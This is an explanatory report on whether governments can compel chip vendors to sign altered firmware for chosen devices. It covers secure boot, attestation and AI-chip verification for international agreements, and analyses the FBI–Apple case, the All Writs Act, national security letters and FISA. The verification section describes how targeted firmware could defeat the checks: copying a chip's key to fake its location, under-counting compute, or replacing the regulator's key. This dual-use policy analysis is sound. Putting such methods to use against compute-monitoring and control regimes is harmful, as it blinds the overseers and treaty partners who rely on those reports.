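# Can a government order a chip vendor to sign altered firmware for chosen devices?

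## How a vendor's signature can change one chosen device

Firmware is the low-level software that starts and controls a device's hardware. It stays in memory when the power is off, and almost all electronic devices contain some, according to NIST, the US standards agency. On many phones, servers and AI chips, the chip runs only firmware that carries a digital signature from the vendor, the company that sells it. This keeps out thieves and hackers, but it also prevents owners from installing firmware the vendor hasn't signed. Anyone who can obtain the vendor's signature can change how one device behaves without affecting any others.

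Police want that signature to open locked phones. In 2016, for example, a US court ordered Apple to write special software for a single iPhone. Intelligence services want it to get into equipment they cannot physically access. Many countries have laws on compelled assistance, which is help that a law or court order obliges a private company to give the government. Whether these laws can require a company to sign firmware varies by country.

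The question matters more now because several proposals for international agreements on AI depend on chips that report how a country uses its computing power. If the chip vendor answers to one party's courts and security services, the other party has to consider what they could make the vendor sign.

### From source code to a running chip

The vendor's engineers write the firmware and compile it into an image, a single file of machine instructions. They put the image through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short number of fixed length, often 256 bits. Change one character of the image and the hash comes out completely different. With a sound hash function, nobody knows a practical way to make two images that share a hash. The vendor then computes a signature from the hash and its signing key, the secret number with which it marks firmware as its own:

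signature = Sign(signing key, Hash(image))

The signing key has a public counterpart. Anyone who holds the public key can check a signature, but cannot make one. The vendor fixes this public key, or a hash of it, in the chip's hardware at manufacture. When the chip powers up, a small piece of permanent code hashes the stored image again and tests whether the signature fits:

Verify(public key, Hash(image), signature) = true or false

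If the signature check fails, the chip does not run the image. This start-up check is called secure boot. Firmware usually loads in stages, and each stage checks the next before handing over control. Apple describes this arrangement as a chain of trust that begins in silicon. AI chips also use secure boot. In NVIDIA's H100, a separate security component authenticates the firmware before the main chip may start, according to product documentation quoted in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024).

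Secure boot checks that the image is exactly the one the vendor signed, but it doesn't check what the image does. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026), a paper on malware in laser sensors, makes the general point that a compromised vendor can produce a malicious image with a valid signature that passes every check, and that a compromised signing key has the same effect. A vendor acting under a government order could technically do the same, because its signature would also be valid.

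An old firmware image keeps its valid signature forever, even if it has a known security hole. Rollback protection can block old images by using a counter in the chip that can only go up. If the owner installs version 7 and raises the counter from 6 to 7, the chip will refuse version 6 despite its valid signature. Petrie warns that this works only on chips where someone has raised the counter; on others, a flawed release stays usable indefinitely. Rollback protection doesn't stop altered firmware from the vendor, because the vendor chooses the version numbers and can call the altered image version 8.

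### An image that runs only on number 1001

Chips commonly carry a device identifier, a number unique to the chip or device and fixed at manufacture. A targeted update is signed firmware built to run only on chosen devices, which it usually recognizes by checking that number.

Suppose a vendor wants to change only the chip with serial number 1001. Its engineers write the altered firmware so that it first reads the chip's serial number and stops unless the number is 1001. Then they hash and sign the whole image as usual. Because the signature is genuine, the image passes the signature check on both chip 1001 and chip 1002. The altered firmware then runs on chip 1001, but on chip 1002 it stops right after checking the serial number.

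Someone who gets hold of the file might try to make it run on another device by changing 1001 to 1002. That edit changes the image's hash, so the signature no longer matches and every chip with secure boot rejects the file. Only the vendor can get around the restriction, because it can change the number and sign the image again. Nearly all the work goes into the first image, since adapting it for a second device takes only one edit and one more signature.

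A vendor can get the same result by tying the signature to the device. Apple's *Secure software updates* describes how Apple does this. The device sends an Apple server the hashes of the software to be installed, its own identifier (ECID) and a random number that prevents anyone from replaying an old answer. The server checks that Apple still permits that version, adds the identifier to the hashes and signs the result. At start-up, the device confirms that the signature covers both the software and its own identifier. Apple's stated purpose is to stop people from reinstalling old versions or copying an authorisation from one device to another. But this also means that Apple already produces a signature for one specific device every time a customer updates.

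It is harder to tell how close AI chips come to this because, as Petrie notes, public documentation of their security features is quite limited. Petrie proposes putting the identifier in a separate licence file that the firmware checks, which depends on an identifier that is very difficult to modify. The comparison of numbers is the same as in the example above.

A targeted update is also hard for outsiders to find. A researcher who buys the same model and reads out its firmware will see the ordinary version. The altered one exists on device 1001 and perhaps on the vendor's servers.

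### What a verification chip would report

A verification chip produces reports that help check whether a state is keeping an agreement on AI. It may be the AI chip itself or a small processor mounted beside it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for such agreements. Seven include a registry of chip locations, five include reports of computing use, and four include verification mechanisms on the chip. One of them, the draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would also allow mechanisms that disable chips remotely if compliance cannot be verified.

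Location is the simplest thing for a chip to report. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a method that the chip manufacturer could deliver as a firmware update. A server at a known location sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs a reply with its own private key, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within time *t* is at most *ct*/2 from the server, where *c* is the speed of light. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server, or about 1,000 if the signal travels through optical fibre.

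Altered firmware cannot make a chip's reply travel faster than light, but it might let another machine reply in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, identify the chip's private key as the main weak point, because anyone who extracts it can fake the chip's location. If the firmware on chip 1001 can read that key, a targeted update could copy it to another machine near the server. That machine would then answer on time while chip 1001 ran somewhere else.

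Altered firmware could also miscount computing work. In Petrie's design, a regulator issues each chip a licence for a set number of clock cycles, and the chip counts them down and halts at zero. The sample licence allows 10^15 cycles, roughly a week of running for a chip at 1.7 gigahertz. Firmware that counted only every second cycle would let the chip run for about two weeks. The chip verifies the regulator's licences with a public key stored in the firmware image, so a new image with the vendor's signature could replace that key with someone else's, and the regulator would lose control of that chip altogether.

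Parts of this are already in commercial use for export controls. On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced that it will require non-US cloud providers that specialise in renting out AI chips to use Fleet Intelligence. Customers use this tool to verify the identity and location of their chips for US government audits, and it covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips so far. Such reports would have to meet a higher standard under an agreement between rival states, because the party reading them may not trust the company behind them.

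Here, "maker state" means the state whose law binds the vendor of a verification chip, and "relying state" means the other party, which must trust that chip. When the chip is in the maker state's data centres, the relying state has to worry about reports that hide a violation. When the chip is in the relying state's data centres, the relying state has to worry about spying, false accusations and remote shutdown. A vendor-signed image for a few hundred listed serial numbers could make any of these possible.

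### Why attestation does not settle the matter

The usual technical way to check which firmware a chip is running is attestation. The chip hashes its firmware, signs the hash with its private key and sends the result to whoever asked. The recipient needs a list of acceptable hashes and some reason to believe that the key belongs to a real chip.

The vendor normally vouches for the chip's key and supplies the expected values. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that, for processors with protected memory regions, the key's certificate chain ends in the vendor's own root certificate. For its data-centre chips, NVIDIA runs the service that compares the evidence with the expected values, and it signs the manifests that those values come from. A customer who uses a different checker still depends on NVIDIA. For example, when Intel's verification service checks NVIDIA chips locally, it still fetches the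 manifests and the certificate status from NVIDIA.

Attestation in this form accepts any firmware that the vendor has signed and put on its list. A state relying on it could also keep its own list of images it has inspected and object to any other hash. This would catch a crude targeted update, but it would not help if the vendor had certified a fake chip. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, points out that the protocol does not prevent a process built jointly by a manufacturer and a spy agency from producing valid attestations. *TrustMee* (2026) proposes a new way of checking attestations, but acknowledges that this method cannot detect false endorsements from a compromised trusted party either, and describes this as a general limit of attestation systems.

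Some researchers are trying to remove the dependence instead. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose an open-source processor that accepts an update only after enough pre-specified stakeholders approve it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) aims, as its title indicates, to avoid needing a processor that both sides trust. Neither paper describes the chips in data centres today.

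### Code, keys and flaws

According to Petrie, an attacker can pass off modified firmware as legitimate by stealing the manufacturer's private key, or by getting an employee to introduce a backdoor or create a modified version. A state with authority over the vendor might order it to hand over the key or produce the altered firmware. It might also demand what the vendor knows about flaws in its own products, which requires no signature. These demands differ considerably in the burden they place on the company and in what the state gains.

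If a government orders a vendor to write and sign altered firmware, the work falls to the vendor's engineers, who know the source code better than the government usually does. The vendor sees every altered image and can lock each one to a serial number, so the government needs the vendor again for each new device. A government with capable engineers might instead supply the finished image and ask only for the signature. This is much less work for the vendor but has the same effect on the chip.

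If a state orders the vendor to hand over its signing key, the state can then sign any firmware image for any device that trusts the key, without involving the vendor or telling it which images or devices it chose. Recovering from this is difficult because the matching public key is built into the hardware of chips already sold, although some chips, including the H100, support revoking a key. The vendor signs its certificates with a separate key, which may be more valuable for cheating on an agreement because its holder could certify a fake chip as genuine.

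If a state orders a vendor to disclose flaws, it can exploit them on chips running the vendor's ordinary firmware, without any change to the firmware or its signature. Some flaws can also defeat attestation. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* cites ÆPIC Leak, a processor flaw that let attackers extract secrets from running programs and forge attestations using software alone. Such a flaw typically exists on every chip of the affected version, so the state chooses its targets when it uses the flaw. It can keep using the flaw until the vendor issues a fix, the owner installs it and the rollback counter moves past the old version.

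### Five questions to put to a law

A statute requiring companies to "assist" the authorities could cover all of these demands or none. How much it matters for signed firmware depends on five questions.

1. Whom does the law bind? Some laws reach only telephone and internet companies, and a chip designer may be neither. The right company can also be hard to identify. Petrie and Aarne note that several manufacturers make components for each AI accelerator, so the firm that signs the network controller's firmware may matter as well as the one whose name is on the chip.

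2. What act can it demand? Handing over existing records is a long way from writing new software, and a law may allow the one without the other. Code, keys and flaws each need a separate answer.

3. Can it name single devices? An order for a listed serial number fits a targeted update exactly. A general rule that changed every chip of a model would be easier for a relying state to discover, because it could examine any sample it bought.

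4. Can the state keep it secret? A gag order is a legal ban on revealing that an order was received or what it says. Under a gag order, a vendor may have to go on assuring foreign customers that its firmware is sound, or else fall silent and let them draw their own conclusions.

5. How can a company refuse? It matters whether the company can go to a court before it has to comply, what grounds it can raise and what penalty it risks. A right of appeal that exists on paper is worth less to a relying state if no company has used it, or if the hearing and the ruling both stay secret.

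## The FBI's 2016 order to Apple

The best-known attempt to use a court to get a targeted update concerned one iPhone in California. On 2 December 2015 Syed Rizwan Farook and his wife, Tashfeen Malik, shot 14 people dead and injured 22 in San Bernardino. Both died in a shoot-out with police later that day. The FBI found Farook's work phone, an iPhone 5c, in a car outside his home. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Motion to Compel Apple Inc. to Comply* (2016), investigators had a search warrant and permission from the phone's owner, the county health department that employed Farook, but they didn't have the passcode.

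Guessing the passcode was risky because iPhones have an optional auto-erase function that destroys the phone's encryption key material after ten wrong passcodes, and Farook might have turned it on. If the passcode had four digits, there were 10,000 possibilities. The latest cloud backup was from 19 October, six weeks before the attack, so anything Farook wrote after the backup might exist only on the phone.

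Apple declined to help voluntarily. On 16 February 2016 prosecutors applied to a federal court for an order, and magistrate judge Sheri Pym signed it the same day without first hearing from Apple.

### What the order required

The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Order Compelling Apple, Inc. to Assist Agents in Search* (2016) lists three functions that Apple's software had to perform. It had to bypass auto-erase, whether or not Farook had switched it on. It had to let the FBI enter passcodes electronically rather than by hand, through the phone's port, Bluetooth, Wi-Fi or some other connection. It also had to avoid adding any delay between attempts beyond what the hardware imposes. The FBI, not Apple, would try the possible passcodes.

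The order also describes one way to do this, using an update targeted at a single phone. Apple would give the FBI a signed image file that would load into the phone's working memory and run from there, without changing the installed operating system or Farook's data. Apple would code the phone's unique identifier into the file so that it would load only on that phone. The FBI would load the file through Device Firmware Upgrade (DFU) mode or another recovery mode. In DFU mode, an iPhone accepts software from a connected computer without starting its normal operating system.

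The order allowed this work to be done at a government site or an Apple site. At an Apple site, the FBI would send its passcode guesses over a remote connection, so the software would never have to leave the company. Apple could use a different technical method if the government agreed. It could also state its reasonable costs, and it had five business days to tell the court if it considered the burden unreasonable.

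An image that runs only in working memory disappears when the phone loses power, which is acceptable for a search because it has to succeed only once. Firmware that made a verification chip under-report its work for a year would have to survive restarts, and the vendor would have to include the change in each later release for that chip.

The two sides disagreed about how much protection the identifier gave. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Reply in Support of Motion to Compel* (2016), filed on 10 March, argued that anyone who stole the software could unlock only Farook's phone, because changing the identifier would invalidate Apple's signature. Five days later Apple (2016) answered with a statement from its engineer Erik Neuenschwander. He explained that Apple makes one operating system for each model and personalises only the signature, at installation. Moving the finished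 software to another phone of the same model would probably take minutes.

These accounts are compatible, because only Apple can sign the retargeted image. But a second order would take Apple far less work than the first, which would weaken the part of its legal defence that relies on the burden of complying.

### The All Writs Act

No statute specifically required Apple to build such software. Prosecutors relied on the All Writs Act, which Congress first passed in 1789. It lets federal courts issue orders that are "necessary or appropriate" in aid of their jurisdiction and "agreeable to the usages and principles of law". Courts use it to fill gaps in the law. For example, if a court summons a prisoner as a witness and the testimony takes two days, the Act lets the court decide where the prisoner sleeps when no other rule covers it.

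The All Writs Act is not limited to any one industry. Courts have used it to get records from a bank and security video from a landlord, so a chip designer couldn't avoid an order based on its line of business alone.

The main precedent is *United States v. New York Telephone Co.* (1977). The phone company had refused to give the FBI the access it needed to install pen registers, which record the numbers dialed from a telephone line. The Supreme Court upheld an order requiring the company to help. Judges applying that decision weigh how close the company is to the matter, how heavy a burden the order places on it, and how necessary its help is. All three factors clearly favored the order against New York Telephone. It was a regulated public utility, suspects were using its lines, it already used pen registers itself, and the government was paying for its help.

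The U.S. Department of Justice argued that Apple remains closely connected to a phone after selling it. Apple owns the operating system and only licenses it to customers, continues to receive data from the phones, and must sign any software they run. The government said Apple could hardly claim to be a bystander when it had built the barrier to the search. Apple replied that it neither owned nor possessed the phone and had no connection to the crime, which had ended months earlier. It also argued that a software licence doesn't connect a manufacturer to whatever a customer does.

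The government's argument against Apple would apply to AI chips with few changes. If a chip runs only firmware signed by its vendor, the vendor keeps much the same control over it after the sale as Apple keeps over an iPhone.

Apple argued that the order was a burden, estimating that the work would occupy six to ten engineers for a substantial part of their time over two to four weeks, according to MacRumors' *Apple Files Official Motion to Vacate Court Order* (2016). That is at most 40 engineer-weeks, including documentation and testing. The U.S. Department of Justice pointed out that Apple had more than 100,000 employees and took in over $200 billion a year. The department also offered to pay reasonable costs.

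Apple put more weight on what would happen once the software existed. It would have to guard a tool that criminals and foreign governments would want, and it expected many more orders. FBI director James Comey had told Congress that he would "of course" go back to the courts in later cases. Apple also said that breaking its own security was deeply offensive to it, whereas the Supreme Court had noted in 1977 that using pen registers was not "offensive" to the phone company. The government answered that a court should consider only the burden of the order before it, and that pressure from foreign governments resulted from Apple's choice to do business in their countries.

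Necessity looked like the easiest point for the government to prove, since the phone would accept only software signed by Apple. Apple objected that the FBI had not shown that other agencies couldn't open the phone. It also complained that investigators had prevented a fresh backup, a possible alternative, by having the county reset Farook's cloud password. Comey had called the reset a mistake. The government replied that a forced backup would have failed anyway, because the phone was off when the FBI found it and wouldn't back itself up until someone entered the passcode. It also denied that it had to ask every agency for help before going to court.

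### Had a court ordered programming before?

Apple said that no court had ever used the Act to make a company build software for the government. The U.S. Department of Justice responded by citing *Mountain Bell*, a 1980 decision of the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court whose rulings bind federal trial courts in California. A judge had ordered a phone company to trace incoming calls, which involved programming twelve computers. The company complained that this tied up its staff and made malfunctions more likely, but the Ninth Circuit upheld the order. The Third Circuit had done much the same in a similar case a year earlier.

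Apple pointed out that the programming in *Mountain Bell* consisted of a technician typing instructions into a teletypewriter, and that the job in the Third Circuit case took less than a minute. Both companies already had tracing functions and used them in their own business, for instance to find faults. The Ninth Circuit had also called its own holding narrow. The government replied that somebody must have spent longer writing the tracing programs. That's probably true, but the court orders hadn't required anyone to write them.

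Apple seems to have the better reading of *Mountain Bell*, which is good authority for making a company use a function it already has but much weaker authority for making it create one it has refused to build. The government also cited a 2006 civil case in which a court made Google write code to extract search data, a job of up to eight full-time days. That is closer to what the FBI wanted from Apple, but the case arose under the rules for civil evidence, which set a different test, and the code only had to extract data from Google's own systems.

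This distinction could work against a chip vendor. A vendor that already offers remote disabling, or licences tied to single chips, would look more like the phone company than Apple did. Researchers have proposed features of this kind for verifying AI agreements.

### What Congress had declined to require

Apple also argued that Congress had already decided how much help companies must give. The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994, or CALEA, requires telephone carriers to build their networks so that police with legal authority can intercept calls. But the law doesn't authorise police to dictate specific designs for equipment or services, and it exempts "information services", which include electronic messaging. Even a carrier doesn't have to decrypt a customer's communications unless it supplied the encryption and has the information needed to undo it.

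Apple argued that it was an information service because it runs iMessage and Mail, and that Congress could not have meant to exempt it from CALEA's duties while leaving it open to heavier ones under the All Writs Act of 1789. It quoted Louis Freeh, the FBI director in 1994, who had assured a senator that if the messages police obtained were encrypted, "that is my problem". Apple added that officials had more recently drafted an expansion of CALEA but dropped it because they didn't expect Congress to agree.

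The U.S. Department of Justice read the 1994 law, CALEA, more narrowly. Its provision on design states that "this subchapter" gives police no authority to dictate design, which leaves open what a court may do under another statute. CALEA also deals with intercepting communications in transit, whereas the FBI wanted data stored on a phone. On the bills that Congress never passed, the government cited *FTC v. Dean Foods*, a 1966 case in which the Supreme Court refused to treat inaction by Congress as a limit on the All Writs Act.

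The government's argument from the wording of the design provision has some merit. Apple's better argument is that Congress has written many laws on assistance to police, and none of them imposes this duty. A company that only designs processors might have to rely on that argument alone, because Apple's claim to the exemption rested on its messaging and media services.

### Code and signatures as speech

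Apple also argued that the order violated the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech and restricts the government's power to make people say things. US courts have held that the amendment covers computer code to some degree. Apple argued that programmers make expressive choices when they write software, and that the order would make them write code expressing a view the company rejected. Apple would then have to sign the result, "thereby endorsing code that it deems dangerous".

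The U.S. Department of Justice replied that the order regulated conduct rather than speech. It argued that Apple could express any opinion in the code's comments as long as the software worked, and that nobody outside the company would read the code. The department relied on *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), in which the Supreme Court let Congress require law schools to give military recruiters access despite the schools' objections. It also argued that people could distinguish Apple's beliefs from what a court makes it do.

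Those replies fit the San Bernardino case well. Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, had published a letter denouncing the order, as EPIC's *Amicus Briefs* recounts, so nobody would have taken the signature as Apple's free choice. The replies are much weaker for a verification chip, because when such a chip reports running vendor-signed firmware, the relying state takes the signature as the vendor's assurance that this is the agreed version. A vendor that signed altered firmware under a secret order would mislead that state, which would have no way of knowing about the order. The vendor's objection to compelled speech ought therefore to be stronger than Apple's, although a court might still decide that national security outweighs it.

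### Footnote 9

The order required Apple to make and sign one software image, and let the company keep its signing key. In footnote 9 of its reply, the U.S. Department of Justice raised the possibility of Apple handing over the key and the source code instead. It said the FBI couldn't change the phone's software itself without the source code and Apple's "private electronic signature", meaning the signing key. The department said it had not asked for these because it thought Apple would find that less palatable, but that if Apple preferred to hand them over, this might mean less labour for its programmers. The footnote cited a 2014 appeals ruling against Lavabit, an email provider that had failed to comply with an order for its encryption key.

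Apple took the suggestion that it hand over its source code and signing key as a threat, and called the security implications catastrophic. The offer was also odd, because the government's brief described the code and key as "the keys to the kingdom" and stressed that it hadn't requested them. The brief also repeated Neuenschwander's view that government staff wouldn't know Apple's software well enough to change it effectively. So the FBI might have struggled to use the code and key, at least at first, though an intelligence service with more engineers and time might manage better.

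The footnote also shows a problem with measuring burden in staff time. Writing software for one phone takes weeks, while handing over a key that works on many phones might take very little effort. A court that counted only hours and dollars would treat the more damaging demand as the lighter burden.

### The ruling in New York

Ten days before the government filed that reply, James Orenstein, a federal magistrate judge in Brooklyn, had rejected its reading of the All Writs Act. In *Memorandum and Order* (Orenstein, 2016), he refused to make Apple unlock the iPhone 5s of Jun Feng, who had pleaded guilty in a methamphetamine case. The government was asking for much less than in California, because Feng's phone ran an older operating system that Apple could get past with methods it already had. Apple had given such help at least 70 times before.

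Orenstein relied mainly on the Act's phrase "agreeable to the usages and principles of law". He held that a court couldn't use the Act to give the government this kind of power when Congress had considered doing so and had not. The government argued that a court may order anything Congress has not prohibited, expressly or by implication. Orenstein thought this absurd, because courts could then keep issuing such orders even if every member of Congress had voted against a bill to authorise them. Under the government's reading, rejecting the bill would not amount to a ban. He also thought CALEA and related laws probably ruled the order out by implication, though he called that a close call.

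Orenstein then found that all three *New York Telephone* factors favoured Apple. He held that Apple was not closely connected to Feng's crimes, because Feng had committed them with his own property, and that Apple's licence for the phone's software did not change this. He warned that if a licence were enough, the closeness factor would soon mean nothing, because more and more products contain licensed software and connect to the internet. AI chips that run their vendor's firmware are an example.

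Orenstein defined the burden on Apple much more broadly than the government did. Besides the direct cost of complying, he counted the growing number of requests and Apple's decisions about what sort of company it wants to be. He asked the government whether a court could make a drug company supply drugs for executions if the company objected to the death penalty. The government replied that this would depend on the law and facts of such a case. Orenstein took the lack of a better answer as a sign that the government's argument had no limit.

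In considering whether Apple's help was necessary, the judge noticed that the government had described, in another case, a tool that Homeland Security could use to bypass iPhone passcodes. Prosecutors explained that the tool might erase Feng's data. By then the government had made so many conflicting statements that the judge considered none of them reliable.

The ruling has limited legal weight because a magistrate judge's decision doesn't bind other courts, and the government promptly asked a district judge to review it. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Order Requiring Apple Inc. to Assist* lists the case as closed in 2016. The U.S. Department of Justice incorrectly told the California court that Orenstein had not mentioned *Mountain Bell*. He cited it in a footnote, by volume and page number, and treated it as a routine application of *New York Telephone*. But he didn't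 discuss the programming, which was the part that mattered in California.

### How the FBI got in

Pym had scheduled a hearing for 22 March. The day before, prosecutors told her that the FBI might have another way into the phone. On 28 March they reported that the FBI had got into it and no longer needed Apple's help. The phone contained only information about Farook's work and nothing about the plot, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Race to unlock San Bernardino shooter’s iPhone was delayed* (2018).

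Amy Hess, a senior FBI official, later raised concerns that colleagues had kept quiet about their capabilities and let her and Comey mislead Congress. Her complaint led to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Special Inquiry Regarding the Accuracy of FBI Statements Concerning its Capabilities* (2018). The inspector general found no evidence that the FBI could open the phone when Comey testified or when the government first went to court, so those statements to Congress and the court were not inaccurate at the time.

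The report was more critical of the FBI's search for alternatives. The cryptographic unit trying to open the phone had not properly consulted a neighbouring unit, which knew of an outside vendor whose technique was about 90% finished (Fortune, 2018). After the neighbouring unit asked the vendor to prioritise the work, the method was ready by 16 March. Six days earlier, prosecutors had told the court it was undisputed that the FBI couldn't unlock the phone without Apple.

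The Los Angeles Times reported that the head of the cryptographic unit was frustrated that the case against Apple could no longer go ahead. Hess said the bureau had seen Farook's phone as "the poster child case" for its wider campaign on encryption. This suggests that a judge should be careful about accepting an agency's word that it has no other option, particularly when some of its staff would like a precedent, though it doesn't show that anyone lied.

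Because the government withdrew, Pym never ruled on Apple's request to cancel the order. The case left open whether the All Writs Act can make a company write and sign new software, and whether CALEA or the First Amendment would prevent this. It also left open whether a court could use the Act to demand a signing key. Apple later changed its hardware in ways that make an order like this one harder to carry out.

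### From a phone in custody to a chip abroad

The San Bernardino order rested on facts that might be absent in a case about a verification chip, and the most important was the warrant. A court can use the All Writs Act only in aid of jurisdiction it already has, which is why the U.S. Department of Justice described the Act as self-limiting. Pym's court had authorised a search, and Apple's help would make that search work. If prosecutors had a similar warrant for evidence on an AI server in the United States, they could ask the chip's vendor for a signed image to unlock the server, and they could model most of their arguments on the Apple case.

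Unlike the order to Apple, an order to make a chip send false reports to a treaty partner would not help recover evidence or carry out a search, so it's hard to see what the court would be aiding. This is some reassurance to a state that relies on those reports and worries that American chips in American data centres will hide a violation.

How reassuring that limit is depends on whether courts would hold to it. Apple asked what would separate the software in this case, which it called "GovtOS", from a "LocationTrackingOS" or an "EavesdropOS" in the next. The government answered that courts would decide later cases on their own facts. At least one decision is reassuring. In 2003 the Ninth Circuit rejected an attempt to turn a car's built-in OnStar communication system into a listening device.

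If the chip sits in another state's data centre, the government also loses physical custody, which it relied on heavily in 2016. It argued then that the software was useless to anyone who didn't have Farook's phone in hand, and that this alone removed much of Apple's worry about misuse. FBI agents can't enter a rival's data centre and put a chip into recovery mode, so the vendor would have to send the altered image as an ordinary update, and the operator would have to install it without realising what it was. The vendor would then be deceiving its own customer, which the government didn't ask of Apple, since Apple's customer, the county, wanted the phone opened.

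The owner's consent probably matters less legally. The government said that the warrant and the county's permission each satisfied the constitutional rules on searches, and in New York it relied on a warrant alone. A foreign operator's refusal would therefore not block an order by itself, but it would deprive the government of one of its more sympathetic arguments.

Some of the 2016 reasoning would still apply to a chip abroad. American courts can still reach an American vendor wherever its products are, the vendor still controls what the chips will run, and the engineering might still take a small team a few weeks. But the filings give no basis for searching a machine in another country, because nobody in either case had to argue the point. A judge would have to go well beyond what Pym ordered, and Orenstein thought even an easier request went too far. On this evidence, the All Writs Act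 looks poorly suited to altering a rival's chips.

But Apple's public fight shouldn't reassure a relying state too much. Before October 2015, the government had obtained Apple's help under the same Act at least 70 times. Apple didn't object to those orders, and Orenstein noted that the proceedings had always been shielded from public scrutiny. A smaller vendor, or one that depends on government contracts and export licences, might not object to a similar order. An agency that wanted to reach chips in a foreign data centre would also be more likely to start with intelligence laws than with a search warrant.

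## National security letters and the secret US surveillance orders

Congress has given US intelligence agencies several powers specifically for getting companies' help, so the agencies don't have to rely on a law from 1789. Most of these powers are used in secret. The best known is the national security letter, a written demand for records that the FBI can issue without a judge's approval. A letter can't make a vendor sign firmware, but some of the other powers come closer.

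### Why a letter stops at records

Five statutes authorise these letters, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Security Letters in Foreign Intelligence Investigations* (2009). Four of them mainly concern financial and credit records. The fifth, section 2709 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code (*Counterintelligence access to telephone toll and transactional records*), applies to a "wire or electronic communication service provider" and covers records "in its custody or possession". The FBI can request a customer's name, address, length of service and telephone billing records. A senior FBI official must certify that the records are relevant to an investigation into international terrorism or spying, and the letter must identify a specific person, organisation, phone number or account.

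In 2007 the FBI asked whether those four items were only examples. It argued that a phone company could also hand over similar subscriber information, such as a date of birth or social security number. The Justice Department's *Requests for Information Under the Electronic Communications Privacy Act* (2008) rejected this and concluded that the list is exhaustive. The department read "billing records" broadly, to include any call records that a company could use for billing, even if it charges a flat fee. But it also cited a 1993 report in which a House committee explained that companies need not create records they don't keep in the ordinary course of business. By the same reasoning, a national security letter surely can't require a company to create firmware.

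Source code, signing keys and descriptions of flaws are not on the list either. A letter might help an agency at an earlier stage, by identifying the person behind an online account. Most chip designers wouldn't receive even that request, because they don't carry anyone's communications.

### The gag on a letter

The FBI can forbid the recipient of a national security letter from telling anyone that the FBI sought or obtained the records. A senior official has to certify that disclosure may endanger national security or someone's life or safety, or interfere with an investigation or diplomatic relations. The recipient can still tell a lawyer and the people it needs to comply with the letter.

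Early versions of the law made a gag very hard to challenge. According to the Congressional Research Service, courts in a case brought by an anonymous recipient made the government go to court itself and carry the burden of justifying the secrecy. The judge then heard the government's evidence in private and upheld the gag, but ordered that the recipient be given an unclassified summary.

Congress wrote a similar procedure into section 3511 of Title 18 in 2015. A recipient can notify the government that it wants a court to review the gag. The government then has 30 days to apply for an order keeping the gag in place, and the judge must grant it if there is reason to believe that disclosure may cause one of the listed harms. The recipient can also ask a court to set aside the demand for records if complying would be unreasonable, oppressive or unlawful.

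Two recipients, the phone company CREDO Mobile and the internet company Cloudflare, argued that this still violated the First Amendment. The Ninth Circuit ruled against them in *In re National Security Letter* (2017). It agreed that a gag restricts speech because of its content, so it applied strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test. It found that the law met that test because protecting national security is a compelling interest, officials have to justify each gag individually, and courts can review it promptly. A chip vendor challenging a gag on free-speech grounds would have to overcome this precedent, at least in the western states.

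The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, publishes the latest official count. Its *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) lists 8,865 national security letters for 2025, containing 29,203 requests for information. A letter asking about three email addresses counts as one letter and three requests. The previous year's report listed 10,854 letters for 2024 and 11,158 for 2023. The fall may be real, but *An Empirical Analysis on the Use and Reporting of National Security Letters* (2024) found inconsistencies within and between the official sources, so small changes in these figures deserve some caution.

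The gag in section 2709 covers only demands for records under that section, so the government would need another legal basis to stop a vendor from disclosing an order to alter firmware.

### Orders that require help

Some surveillance laws require companies to do more than hand over files. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, or FISA, set up a secret court of federal judges to approve spying inside the United States. The Wiretap Act of 1968 lets ordinary courts approve the interception of calls, messages and conversations in criminal investigations. Both laws contain a clause on assistance, worded in much the same way.

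| Power | Who must help | What they must provide | Who approves each target |
|---|---|---|---|
| FISA surveillance order | Carrier, landlord, custodian "or other specified person" | "all information, facilities, or technical assistance necessary" | Surveillance court |
| FISA search order | Landlord, custodian "or other specified person" | "all information, facilities, or assistance necessary" | Surveillance court |
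| Wiretap Act order | Communications provider, landlord, custodian "or other person" | "all information, facilities, and technical assistance necessary" | Ordinary court |
| Section 702 directive | Electronic communication service provider | "all information, facilities, or assistance necessary" | Intelligence agencies, under rules the surveillance court approves |

The U.S. Code's *Issuance of order*, in the copy published by FindLaw, sets the wording for surveillance orders. It requires the company to protect the secrecy of the surveillance and to cause "a minimum of interference" with the services the target receives. The government pays for the company's help at the prevailing rate, and the company must keep any records of it under security procedures that the Attorney General and the intelligence director approve. These conditions would keep an order for a targeted update secret without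 a separate gag order.

A chip vendor could be an "other specified person", since the phrase isn't limited to any industry. A judge would have to find probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. That would be easy to show for a rival government, which is a foreign power by definition.

It is less certain that "technical assistance" includes writing and signing new firmware. The government could argue that the words cover anything necessary for the surveillance, and that only the vendor can provide the signature. The vendor could answer that Congress meant help like a phone company connecting a line or a landlord opening a door. No published decision settles this, though Yahoo's scanning of its users' email in 2015 suggests that secret orders have involved difficult technical work. The surveillance court could have decided the question in a ruling that remains classified.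 According to ODNI, officials have had 180 days since 2024 to review any significant ruling for declassification. They can still black out the important parts.

The purpose of the help sets a clearer limit, much as it does under the All Writs Act. A surveillance order must be for collecting information, so it could not cover firmware that only falsified its reports, though it might cover firmware that secretly copied data from a chip.

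A judge who issues a FISA search order must specify what may be "seized, altered, or reproduced", according to the text at OpenJurist, so FISA allows for changing property during a search. But a significant purpose of the search must be to obtain foreign intelligence, so agents might get permission to alter a chip in order to copy its data, but probably not just to change what it reports.

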